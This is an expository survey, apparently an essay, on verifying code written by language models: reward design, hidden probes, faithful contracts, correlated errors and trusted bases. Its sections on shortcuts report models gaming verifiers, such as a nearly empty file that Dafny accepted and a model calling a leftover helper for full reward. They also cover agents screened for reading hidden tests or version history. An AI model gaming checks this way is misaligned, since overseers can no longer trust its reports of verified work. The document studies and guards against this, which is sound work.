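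Partial credit can give incorrect code a higher score than correct code. In one code generation task, the model had to find two array entries with a given sum, and it chose an algorithm that works only on sorted arrays. It copied most of the postcondition into the loop invariant, as some students did. The invariant failed, but this apparently did not lower the score, because the fixed counts come from the contract alone, which has no loops. Ω was 1.0. The model's later program used a correct algorithm without invariants and got only 0.67. The bonus limits this problem, since a verified program scores at least 2 and an unfinished one at most 1.

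### Hidden probes and a proof specialist

For annotation repair, a known proof exists, and Ma and colleagues use its annotations as *hidden probes* to give finer partial credit. The model never sees these probes. The system inserts each one into the submitted program as an assertion, at its original position, and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it.

Inserting the probe as a loop invariant would give misleading results. The verifier assumes every invariant at the start of a pass through the loop, so it would use the probe as a premise when proving the probe. Ma and colleagues tried this with deliberately useless annotations, and most of the probes passed. When they inserted the probes as assertions, only about a third as many passed.

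They also drop any probe that passes without annotations. This removes about two thirds of the probes on DafnyBench and leaves most programs with no probes. A valid proof that differs from the known one may fail some probes, but it still gets the bonus for a verified program.

Code generation has no probes, but a second model helps with the proofs. Most models that Ma and colleagues started from were much better at writing code than proofs, so they trained one copy on annotation repair alone and then froze it as a *proof specialist*. During code generation, the specialist replaces the annotations in each submission with its own. The verifier and the audit check both versions, and the better score counts, so bad annotations from the specialist can't lower the score.

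In one task, the model's code sorts numbers by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining one to the end of a list. The model's invariant was that the list is sorted. This is true on every run but isn't inductive, because it doesn't rule out a remaining number smaller than the last one in the list. The specialist added the condition that no number in the list is larger than any remaining number, and the verifier accepted the program. In a training run without a specialist, the model made five submissions for the same task and never found that invariant.

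### What the training achieved

The study trained five Qwen models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the largest, as the percentage of DafnyBench programs set aside for testing that passed both the verifier and the audit:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| imitating the benchmark's own solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
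| pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On code generation, training with the graded reward led to 116 verified programs out of 124, compared with 88 for the pass-or-fail reward. On annotation repair, the difference was only two programs out of 129. Shortcuts earned nothing under the pass-or-fail reward either, so the comparison mainly measures the value of partial credit, not the audit. For every kind of training, Ma and colleagues reported the model version that did best on the test programs, which makes the trained results look slightly too good.

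The specialist accounts for a small part of the gain. Without it, training with the graded reward reached 88.7% on code generation, six programs fewer than with the specialist. For the smallest model, the specialist was too weak to make a difference.

The trained model did better when it also had to write the code. It could then choose code that was easy to prove, and it had the specialist's help. Many DafnyBench contracts are also incomplete, so simpler code may satisfy them. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% on code generation and 95.4% on annotation repair, so the trained model's remaining weakness is mostly in proving code that it can't change.

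The model trained on Dafny also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on code generation in Verus, a language it had never seen in training.

### Verified programs and repository patches

DafnyBench consists mostly of short programs. To get closer to ordinary software work, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) starts from 500 reported issues in widely used Python projects. For each issue, it provides a contract and a small program, separate from the project's own code, that models the behaviour of the correct fix. Where this program calls existing functions, axioms describe what those functions do, and the researchers tested the axioms by running the real functions. One version of the benchmark uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, and two use Lean.

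One experiment on the benchmark tested whether a contract helps a model fix the issue. Without one, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the project's hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Asking it to write and verify its own contract first barely changed the rate. Supplying the contract raised the rate to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verifier. The contract also shows which functions need changing, but the rate was about seven percentage points higher with the contract than with that information alone.

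The model's own contracts were the weak point. Other model sessions, instructed to look for faults, passed only 56% of them. The rest usually failed because they left out part of the behaviour that the issue required.

In the training study, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from verifying 56.3% of the held-out SWE-Proof code generation tasks to verifying all of them. On annotation repair, it went from 3.1% to 68.8%. Partial credit should matter most for repair, because almost no early attempt verified. The repair tasks are also a harder selection, since Nagini needs no annotations for nearly half of the 500 programs.

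Ma and colleagues then asked for both a verified Nagini program and a patch to the actual repository. In the test round with the best verification rate, 88.1% of the episodes ended with a fully verified program. In a different round, which had the best patches, 95 of 109 programs verified but only 79 patches (72.5%) passed the project's tests, so at least 16 issues had a verified program and a failing patch.

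The gap exists because the proof is about the Nagini program, while the tests run the patch, and nothing in the task proves that the two behave alike. The contract may also leave out details that the repository needs. For example, one contract for renaming a database model requires the program to return an empty list of operations if the table name stays the same and a non-empty list if it changes. A program that returned one arbitrary operation whenever the name changed would satisfy this contract, but a patch that did the same would presumably break the database.

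The gap between verifying a program and producing a working patch seems much smaller with a stronger model. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 the contract. They required a verified program and a patch that passed the tests, and other model sessions had to judge that the program and patch matched. With Nagini, 95.0% of the issues met all three conditions, though the match was only judged and not proved.

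Training raised the share of the Qwen model's patches that passed from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the model's verification rate rose from a starting value of 76.1%. In a separate run without the specialist, 62.4% of the patches passed at the start and 63.3% in the last test round. With one run of each kind and 109 issues, it is hard to say how much learning to prove programs helps with fixing repositories.

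### How often models take shortcuts

The same training study has the best available figures. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. After training, the rate was near zero for the largest model, and on SWE-Proof code generation it fell to 0.4%. In the runs that also asked for a patch, no submission assumed a verification condition without proving it.

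The audit also rejects accidental damage, so these figures are not rates of cheating. In one repair episode, the model replaced a `for` loop it wasn't supposed to change with an equivalent `while` loop. Two turns later it submitted a nearly empty file. Dafny accepted it because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit lowered the score to −0.6. The model then restored the original program and verified it properly. In another episode, some of the model's own commentary ended up in the program. Neither episode looks like an attempt to deceive the verifier, but a reward based only on the verifier's verdict would have given the empty file full credit.

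For *SWE-Proof*, Ma and colleagues looked for a different kind of shortcut, in which an agent finds the answer instead of working it out. They screened 53,500 episodes for attempts to recover the fix from the project's version history, read a hidden test, reach the network or open the benchmark's own files. They found serious matches in 332 episodes, or 0.6%, but most of these were searches of a folder that didn't exist in the agent's environment. They excluded no episodes for cheating. They didn't screen for altered contracts or assumed VCs, so the results don't show how often either occurred.

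Other work reports shortcuts without usable rates. Bursuc and colleagues screen submissions for several patterns they had seen or expected in their vericoding tests. Zhao and colleagues report the share of verified programs that their judge rejected, but this share combines bypassed proofs with genuine proofs of simpler algorithms. No published rate for any current frontier model seems to separate deliberate shortcuts from accidents. Ma and Zhang's group report no training run without the audit, so their results don't show how much worse the problem would have become.

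An audit can't help when the frozen task already contains a shortcut. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model on Dafny tasks, some of which still included a helper function that computed the answer. The model earned the full reward by calling the helper. It hadn't changed any contracts or assumed any verification conditions, so the remedy was to repair the tasks.

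## What changes when the author is a model instead of a student

A course and an automated gate (a check that code must pass before anyone uses it) can use the same verifier for different reasons. The instructors at Clemson wanted students to learn to reason about programs, so a failed attempt was useful if the student learned from it. A gate only has to keep wrong programs out, whether or not the author understood the proof.

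Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, describe an experiment in which these two standards came apart. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto each had 30 minutes for each of two Dafny problems. They could use GPT-4.1 for one problem, chosen at random, but not for the other. In half of each problem the students got the contract and wrote the code, and in the other half they wrote both from an English description. The researchers graded the work by hand, out of 20:

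| Part of the problem | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| contract given | 19.52 | 9.90 |
| contract written by the student | 15.26 | 8.82 |
| average | 17.39 | 9.36 |

All 14 students passed with the model and only five without it. (The paper's text says the average score rose by 5.04 points, but the averages it reports differ by 8.03.) The model helped less with contracts. When students had to write both the code and the specification with its help, they scored about three points lower on the specification.

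One student wrote no code without the model and scored 19 out of 20 with it, although the solution didn't verify. An instructor can reasonably give that score for a nearly finished proof, but a gate would have rejected the solution. Only seven students got a fully verified solution to the first part without much manual work, and only two did for the second.

The experiment measured the grades students got with help, so it can't show what they learned. One student got a correct answer from the model, didn't realize it was correct, and asked for changes. Seven students said they trusted the model, two of them because Dafny could check its suggestions. That is a good reason to trust the model if an instructor wrote the contract, but a much weaker one if the model wrote it.

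### One misreading in both the contract and the code

At Clemson, a student who misunderstood an exercise would usually write code that failed against the instructor's contract. A model that writes both the contract and the code can put the same misunderstanding into each, so the verifier checks the code against a contract with the same mistake.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example of how easily a contract can copy the code. A programming problem defines a shape that starts as one cell and at each step gains every cell that shares a side with it. The code correctly computes the number of cells after n − 1 steps as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 got only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also got the problem statement, it defined the count step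 by step, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula. The copied contract was easier to prove because it hardly described the problem, and it would have verified just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

The researchers then gave three models 903 wrong C programs, written by people for programming contests, together with the problem statements. They asked for a contract for each program without saying that the code was wrong. A contract that matched the problem should have made verification fail. For comparison, they did the same with 500 correct programs:

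| Model | Wrong programs verified | Contract followed the bug | Contract too weak | Correct programs verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 | 73 of 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 | 126 of 500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 | 78 of 500 |

Even a low rate of false acceptances matters when few correct programs are verified. GPT-5.5's contracts accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs and 25.2% of the correct ones. If half of all submitted programs were wrong, about 13% of the verified programs would be wrong, and for GPT-5.4-mini the share would be 39%. The models had one attempt with their reasoning mode off, so these rates are probably worse than a careful user would get today. The split between copied bugs and weak contracts is also approximate, since it comes from running tests and agreed only moderately with human judgement.

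More rounds of repair don't reliably fix this. For a wrong program, a failed proof is the right outcome, but a repair loop is designed to eliminate it. Wang and colleagues added a model that could stop the loop when it judged the contract faithful. With up to three rounds, the number of wrong programs that got a suitable contract rose for two models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5, from 256 to 251. *From Natural Language to Verified C* sent every failure to a step that could revise the code and the contract together. This removed some errors but let through more contracts that were nearly empty.

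### Keeping the code away from the checker's author

An obvious precaution is to have someone who hasn't seen the code write the contract. The best evidence for this comes from research on tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs from five models and asked the same models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session with only the task description.

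Showing the model the description alongside the code recovered very little of the difference, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help either. The tests written after the code often triggered the faulty behaviour, but their expected results were apparently wrong in the same way as the program. Even in the better case, the tests missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately picked faults that were hard to find.

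A model can also write the contract first and then write code to satisfy it, as in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026). This order prevents the contract from copying bugs in the code. But if the model misreads the request when it writes the contract, the code will repeat the mistake.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, withhold information at a later stage. One model translates the finished contract into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The contract guarantees this:

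```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

According to the translation, `c` contains every element except the last, so the second model detects that the contract removes the wrong end. A model that has just processed the instruction "remove the front element" is more likely to interpret the contract as doing that.

On 362 Dafny contracts, this method scored 93.1, the average of the percentage of good contracts it accepted and the percentage of bad ones it rejected. A single model that saw the request and the contract together scored 84.0, or 88.9 when given a list of harmless differences to ignore. Dafny verified the code that came with each of the 182 bad contracts. The two-step method's advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, at least in a variant where the judge also saw the contract, so withholding the request may matter less as models improve. The test also used planted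 errors and clear requests. If a request is ambiguous, the second model may choose the same wrong reading as the contract's author.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Having separate authors helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three languages by five coding agents running various models. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

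Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions computed the circle through all three, which is often larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. If the contract's author made the same mistake, the verifier would accept the code. Using a different agent gave little protection. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

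*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diversity helps when several programs vote on the answer. Groups of three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved 27%. Using different prompts made almost no difference, so telling one model to act as "programmer" and then as "specifier" is unlikely to produce two independent authors. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, where requests are also most likely to be vague.

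Models also make the same mistakes outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports 87%, and a vote among its 15 models did worse than the best single model. Kim and colleagues also found that errors overlapped more between more accurate models. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, so it isn't clear whether the overlap will grow or shrink as models improve.

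None of these studies had one model write the contract and another write the code, but a rough calculation illustrates how much a second model might help. Suppose each model misreads one task in ten. If one model writes both the contract and the code and repeats every misreading, 10% of tasks end with a wrong program that verifies. Suppose instead that a second model writes the code, misreads half of the tasks that the first misread, and chooses the same wrong reading in 60% of those cases. The rate falls to 10% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%. If the two models' misreadings were independent, it would be 10% × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6%. Correlated errors therefore remove much of the benefit of a second model, but it still helps because most disagreements cause failed proofs that somebody can investigate.

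When a request is ambiguous, only the person who made it can say which reading is right. Carreira and colleagues recommend that companies using a model for verification put their human effort into the specification, because the model was worse at that part.

### What kind of feedback helps a model

RESOLVE displays each failed VC as a goal with its givens because a student is supposed to reason from the givens to the goal. Kabbani and colleagues compare this to working in a proof assistant. Professional users also want better explanations. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025), poor error messages tied with slow tools as the problem developers most often added in their own words.

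A model needs at least to know that the proof failed. In an experiment in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), all 15 runs with verifier feedback ended in a verified program, while all 15 runs without it stopped with a program that still failed at least one verifier. Whether the content of the feedback matters is less clear. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reviews three studies of ordinary code in which some models got real feedback and others got a placebo, such as a bare notice that the code had failed. One study found that the real content helped, and two found no clear advantage.

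Counterexamples could provide better feedback, but the ones the solver produces are often unreadable. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus program that finds the largest entry of an array. Verus turned it into a 7,083-line query, and Z3 returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log. The values in the log included an array of length 1,681 with most entries unspecified. Verus's developers have stopped supporting counterexamples because the values were misleading.

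ExVerus has the model write a much smaller query about the failed condition, in terms of the program's own variables. For the same program, this gave an array of two entries, both −1, and a running maximum of 0. The error is easy to see because 0 isn't in the array. For failed invariants, ExVerus then runs one pass of the loop from these values to check that they break the invariant. It generates five candidate repairs and keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples.

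The next table compares this with a loop that returns only Verus's error messages, by percentage of programs verified. The middle column is a version that shows the model the counterexamples and general repair advice, but doesn't check the counterexamples or use them to choose between candidates.

| Model and benchmark | Error messages | Counterexamples shown | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, VerusBench | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
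| DeepSeek-V3.1, HumanEval | 11.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VerusBench | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 29.4 | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Reading counterexamples helped the weaker model somewhat and Claude hardly at all. On 28 harder LeetCode problems, both models verified one fewer program with counterexamples than with error messages. Most of Claude's gain came from the full system, which also gets more candidates per round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the counterexamples. But they seem useful for choosing a repair. In a separate test with one counterexample per failure, 71% of the candidates that ruled it out went on to verify, compared with 25% of the others.

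Models may also learn to make better use of counterexamples. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a model to write a counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof in one go. The model solved 61.6% of 471 Verus problems on the first attempt, 5.7 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published study seems to have compared how a model performs when given the goal and givens, as in RESOLVE's format, with how it performs when given an error message. The closest work is the tool by Li and colleagues that checks each step of a model's argument for a failed VC, roughly as an instructor does when a student explains a proof.

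### Hundreds of attempts

Almost every student group at Clemson found the invariant for `Append` by its seventh attempt. A model can make hundreds of attempts overnight, so small weaknesses in the gate matter much more. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being a wrong program that the gate accepts, whether through a weak contract, a shortcut that the integrity audit misses or a bug in the prover. The chance of at least one such acceptance is

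1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

in 500 attempts, and 0.7% in seven. To keep it below 1% over 500 attempts, the rate for each attempt would have to be about 0.002%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and all carry the same risk. Attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, so if the first hundred miss a gap in the contract, the rest may miss it too, and the true figure would be lower than 39%. It could also be higher, because the model revises its code in response to error messages, and each one reveals a little more about what the gate will accept. The risk would be higher still with a model whose training rewarded getting code accepted by any route.

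A repair loop normally stops at the first acceptance, which is often an honest proof. What matters then is how likely each kind of acceptance is. If an attempt has a chance s of being a correct program with a valid proof and a chance f of being a false acceptance, the share of false ones among all first acceptances is f / (s + f), provided the loop runs until something passes. With f at 0.1%:

| Chance of an honest success per attempt | Share of acceptances that are false |
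|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The same gate is therefore quite reliable on easy tasks and unreliable on very hard ones. In the last row, no program can meet the contract, so any acceptance is a mistake. A program that passes on the 400th attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the second, even though the verifier's report looks the same for both.

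### Invariants that nobody wrote

When a student finds an invariant, someone can usually explain why the loop works, though some of the Clemson groups found the right invariant without understanding it. When a model finds the invariant, there may be no one who can explain the loop. This doesn't affect the proof, which the verifier checks either way.

The lack of understanding starts to matter when somebody changes the program. Suppose a maintainer wants `Flip_onto` to move only the first k entries of S onto T. The old proof fails because the contract and the loop's stopping point have changed. The main clause of the loop invariant, Reverse(S) o T = Reverse(#S) o #T, is still true after every pass, because each pass does what it did before. Together with a new clause that counts the entries moved so far, it is enough to prove the new postcondition. A maintainer who knows what the main clause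 means will keep it, but one who doesn't can't easily tell whether the failed VC comes from an outdated annotation or a bug in the new code.

A maintainer who changes a contract can ask a model to repair the proof. If the new contract is right and the model succeeds, nobody needs to understand the invariant even then. But if the model fails, the maintainer has to take over a proof that no person has ever followed, probably for one of the harder programs, since the model would have managed the easy ones. For code that people expect to change often, it may be worth having someone read and explain the main invariants while the proof still works.

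## What a proof about source code leaves out

A proof about source code assumes that several pieces of software and hardware correctly translate that code into machine code and run it. Engineers call these pieces, together with the contract itself, the *trusted base*, because a fault in any of them can make a program misbehave even when the verifier reports no failed verification conditions.

| Part of the trusted base | What the proof takes for granted | What a fault can do |
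|---|---|---|
| VC generator | if all the VCs are true, the code meets its contract | let a wrong program pass |
| prover | it never reports a false VC as proved | let a wrong program pass |
| compiler or translator | the machine code does what the source code does | turn a correct program into a wrong one |
| external code | it meets the contract that somebody wrote for it | make a premise of the proof false |
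| operating system and hardware | they behave as documented | make a premise of the proof false |

### Wrong verdicts and wrong translations

Suppose a model writes a `Max` that returns the smallest entry, and the verifier accepts it because a bug in the VC generator drops the clause that no entry is larger than the result. A reviewer can find the mistake by reading the source code. Now suppose the source code and the proof are both right, but the compiler reverses the comparison. The program again returns the smallest entry, but the source contains no mistake, so someone has to run or inspect the compiled program to notice. For this reason, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes bugs in a verifying compiler's code generator as particularly insidious.

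In a refinement loop, where an AI revises a program until the verifier accepts it, a bug that makes the verifier accept incorrect programs should matter more than an equally rare compiler bug. Over hundreds of attempts, the loop selects for programs that trigger the verifier's bug, but not for programs that trigger the compiler's, because the verifier doesn't check the compiled code.

Nezamabadi's *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that people have found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier lets it accept a false claim. Researchers often find such bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C and exposed several soundness bugs in commercial tools that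 check whether a circuit design matches a C program. Chip designers trust those tools enough to approve designs based on their results. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

Many faults in provers do less harm. *ELFuzz* (2025) reports five bugs in cvc5, an SMT solver comparable to Z3. Two caused endless loops, two caused crashes, and none made the solver report a false formula as proved. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists errors that a fuzzer found in VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs. A crash can leave a correct program unproved, but it can't get a wrong program accepted if the surrounding software counts a crash as a failure. The fifth cvc5 bug, in the code that prints an error message, is more worrying because an attacker might have used it to run commands on the machine that does the checking.

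A separate checker for the solver's proofs, like the one used with Sundance, doesn't check whether a VC was the right one to prove, so the VC generator remains in the trusted base. Nezamabadi removes the generator from the trusted base for a subset of Dafny by using one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The subset includes loops, arrays and methods that call each other recursively.

Another option is to build the whole verifier inside a proof assistant, so that the proof assistant's small checker can check every step. Velvet, a verifier in the style of Dafny, does this in Lean. However, according to slides from Lean (2026), generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far".

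### Faults in compilers

Solidity is the main language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) describes a fuzzer that found 25 bugs that made the Solidity compiler produce wrong code without any warning. Eight were in released versions. The developers caught the others before release, some during code review.

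Verus programs go through the ordinary Rust compiler, which uses a widely shared code generator called LLVM. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) found 46 closed reports labelled as miscompilations among the Rust compiler's public bug reports. A closer look at 28 candidates showed that eight were LLVM bugs. LLVM's own tracker has far more, and 119 of the reports the paper collected from it carried a miscompilation label. These totals don't measure how likely a given program is to be affected. Most programs probably never trigger such a bug, but a Verus proof doesn't protect those that do.

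Compilers can also be proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the code it produces behaves like the source code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports many orders of magnitude fewer bugs in its releases than in those of ordinary compilers. The bugs people found were in the parts without a proof, mostly in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. Nezamabadi's verified compiler for Dafny connects to another verified compiler, CakeML, so the guarantee extends to the machine code for programs in the supported subset.

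Sometimes a language model does the translation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software kit's code in Lean. The exercise led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this a very good way to find bugs but don't think it settles whether the code is correct. A proof about the Lean version applies to the original only if the translation is faithful, and the proof doesn't check that. The same gap exists between SWE-Proof's verified programs and repository patches.

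### Code that the proof assumes is correct

In the best-known study of this problem, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

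All the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, or the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. During a study of more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. The proofs therefore seem to have kept bugs out of the protocols, but users of these systems could still get wrong answers.

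Lecture notes on the study, MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, trace the problem to wrong assumptions about the unverified parts, such as the operating system's code for sending packets. In a contract, such an assumption looks like any other premise. If the contract for a `send` operation guarantees that the packet leaves the machine, but the real operation can fail without reporting it, the verifier may prove that every client gets a reply even though some never do.

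Newer cases follow the same pattern. The verified code in libcrux, a cryptographic library, relied on the library's layer of *intrinsics*, functions that each stand for a single processor instruction. Symbolic Software (2026), a sharp critic of the library's developers, reports that a bug in the intrinsics made libcrux produce wrong cryptographic results. The developers said the bug was in the intrinsics and not in the verified code. Symbolic Software concedes that this was accurate, but users of the library still got wrong results.

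A more encouraging test involved lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The experimenter, writing on kirancodes.me, removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers overnight. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Claude found two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs, and one in a parser that had no proofs.

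Hardware faults are rarer, but they do occur. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results for certain divisions. A program validly proved correct could still have returned wrong results on that processor, because the proof would have assumed that division works correctly.

### Properties that a contract doesn't mention

A program can also disappoint its users even when every part of the trusted base works, because an ordinary contract only relates an operation's result to its inputs. It doesn't cover how long the operation takes, how much memory it needs, what it reveals to an observer, or what happens if other code runs at the same time.

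**Running time.** A termination measure shows that a loop ends, but not that it ends soon. Most of AxDafny's verified programs, for example, were too slow for the competition. A programmer can put a limit on running time into the contract by adding a counter. In `Flip_onto`, let c start at 0 and increase by 1 on every pass, and add this clause to the invariant:

c + |S| = |#S|

The invariant c + |S| = |#S| holds on entry, when c is 0 and S is still the incoming stack. Each pass adds 1 to c and removes one entry from S, so the sum stays the same. At the end S is empty, which gives c = |#S|, so the verifier can prove that the loop makes exactly one pass for each entry. Any verifier that can handle the original invariant can handle this one too. The counter tracks passes, not seconds, so a slow `Push` would go unnoticed unless its own contract had a counter too.

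**Memory use.** The same technique can count the memory a program requests. Recursive calls also use memory, which an ordinary contract doesn't cover. The corrected queue reversal calls itself once for every entry, so it could run out of memory on a long enough queue even though the verifier has proved every VC.

**Information leaks.** An operation that returns whether a guess matches a secret password of eight lower-case letters can stop at the first wrong letter or always compare all eight. Both versions satisfy the same contract, but the first takes longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion).

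A normal postcondition can't rule this out, because it describes a single run and a leak shows up only when two runs are compared. Two runs with the same guess and different secrets must take the same steps. One way to check this is to write a program that contains both runs, record the steps of each in an extra variable, and have the verifier prove that the two records are equal. Some verifiers, including Nagini, support comparing runs in this way. A compiler can still undo the protection by replacing the slow comparison with a faster one that stops early, since the result is the same.

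**Concurrency.** Suppose two threads each run `x := x + 1`, starting from x = 5. If both read 5 before either writes, x ends up as 6 instead of 7. The assignment rule assumes that nothing else changes x while the assignment runs, so a proof based on it covers neither thread. VerCors, VeriFast and Verus can handle concurrent code. Roughly speaking, the proof must show that a thread has permission to use a piece of memory, and two threads can't both have permission to write to it. This takes more annotations, and it only covers threads included in the verification.

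### Proving the machine code

If the proof is about the machine code itself, nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt to produce such proofs with Claude, in collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. The team worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software.

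These libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary input to the library. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 such tests in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted them. The compiled programs were machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.

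The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions has some 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, since the kernel checks them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. Where it had to change the code first, the proof covers the repaired library, not the version people had been using.

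The method differs from push-button checking of contracts in more than the compiler:

| | Push-button checking | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | source code | RISC-V machine code |
| What it shows | each operation meets its contract | one test program never crashes |
| Who finds the proof | the prover, with help from annotations | Claude, writing in Rocq |
| What checks the proof | usually nothing | Rocq's kernel |

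The property is also much weaker than a good contract. A `Max` that always returns 0 would pass, because it never crashes. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and they cover only what the chosen tests call. A new compiler version may also produce different machine code, which would need a new proof, while a proof about source code would still hold.

The trusted base is smaller but still includes the theorem's statement, Rocq's kernel, and the models of the processor and of Linux. The models assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program with all its library code built in. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared library code when the program starts) and misbehaving hardware as remaining risks.

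A more practical limit is that few people run these binaries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the team's acknowledgement that most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Anyone who compiles a library for a laptop gets different machine code and has to trust a compiler again. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence that the source code has no such crash, but it doesn't cover the machine code that runs on the laptop.

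Leip's team, from two security companies, is trying to close this gap for x86, where the machine code is harder to reason about. In glibc, the function that compares two strings takes 316 instructions on the processor they chose, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version from a simpler library. The team has proved how a complete x86 program behaves from start to exit. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in their test machine and that every request for memory succeeds. It does not rule out a crash in glibc's start-up code before the program's own code runs.

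The same project at Anthropic also used push-button verification. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the language's written rules. The standard interpreter, CPython, has no formal contract, so somebody had to check that those rules matched it. According to OpenNET, the two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so involved known edge cases. The proof is about Rust source code, so Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler are back in the trusted base.

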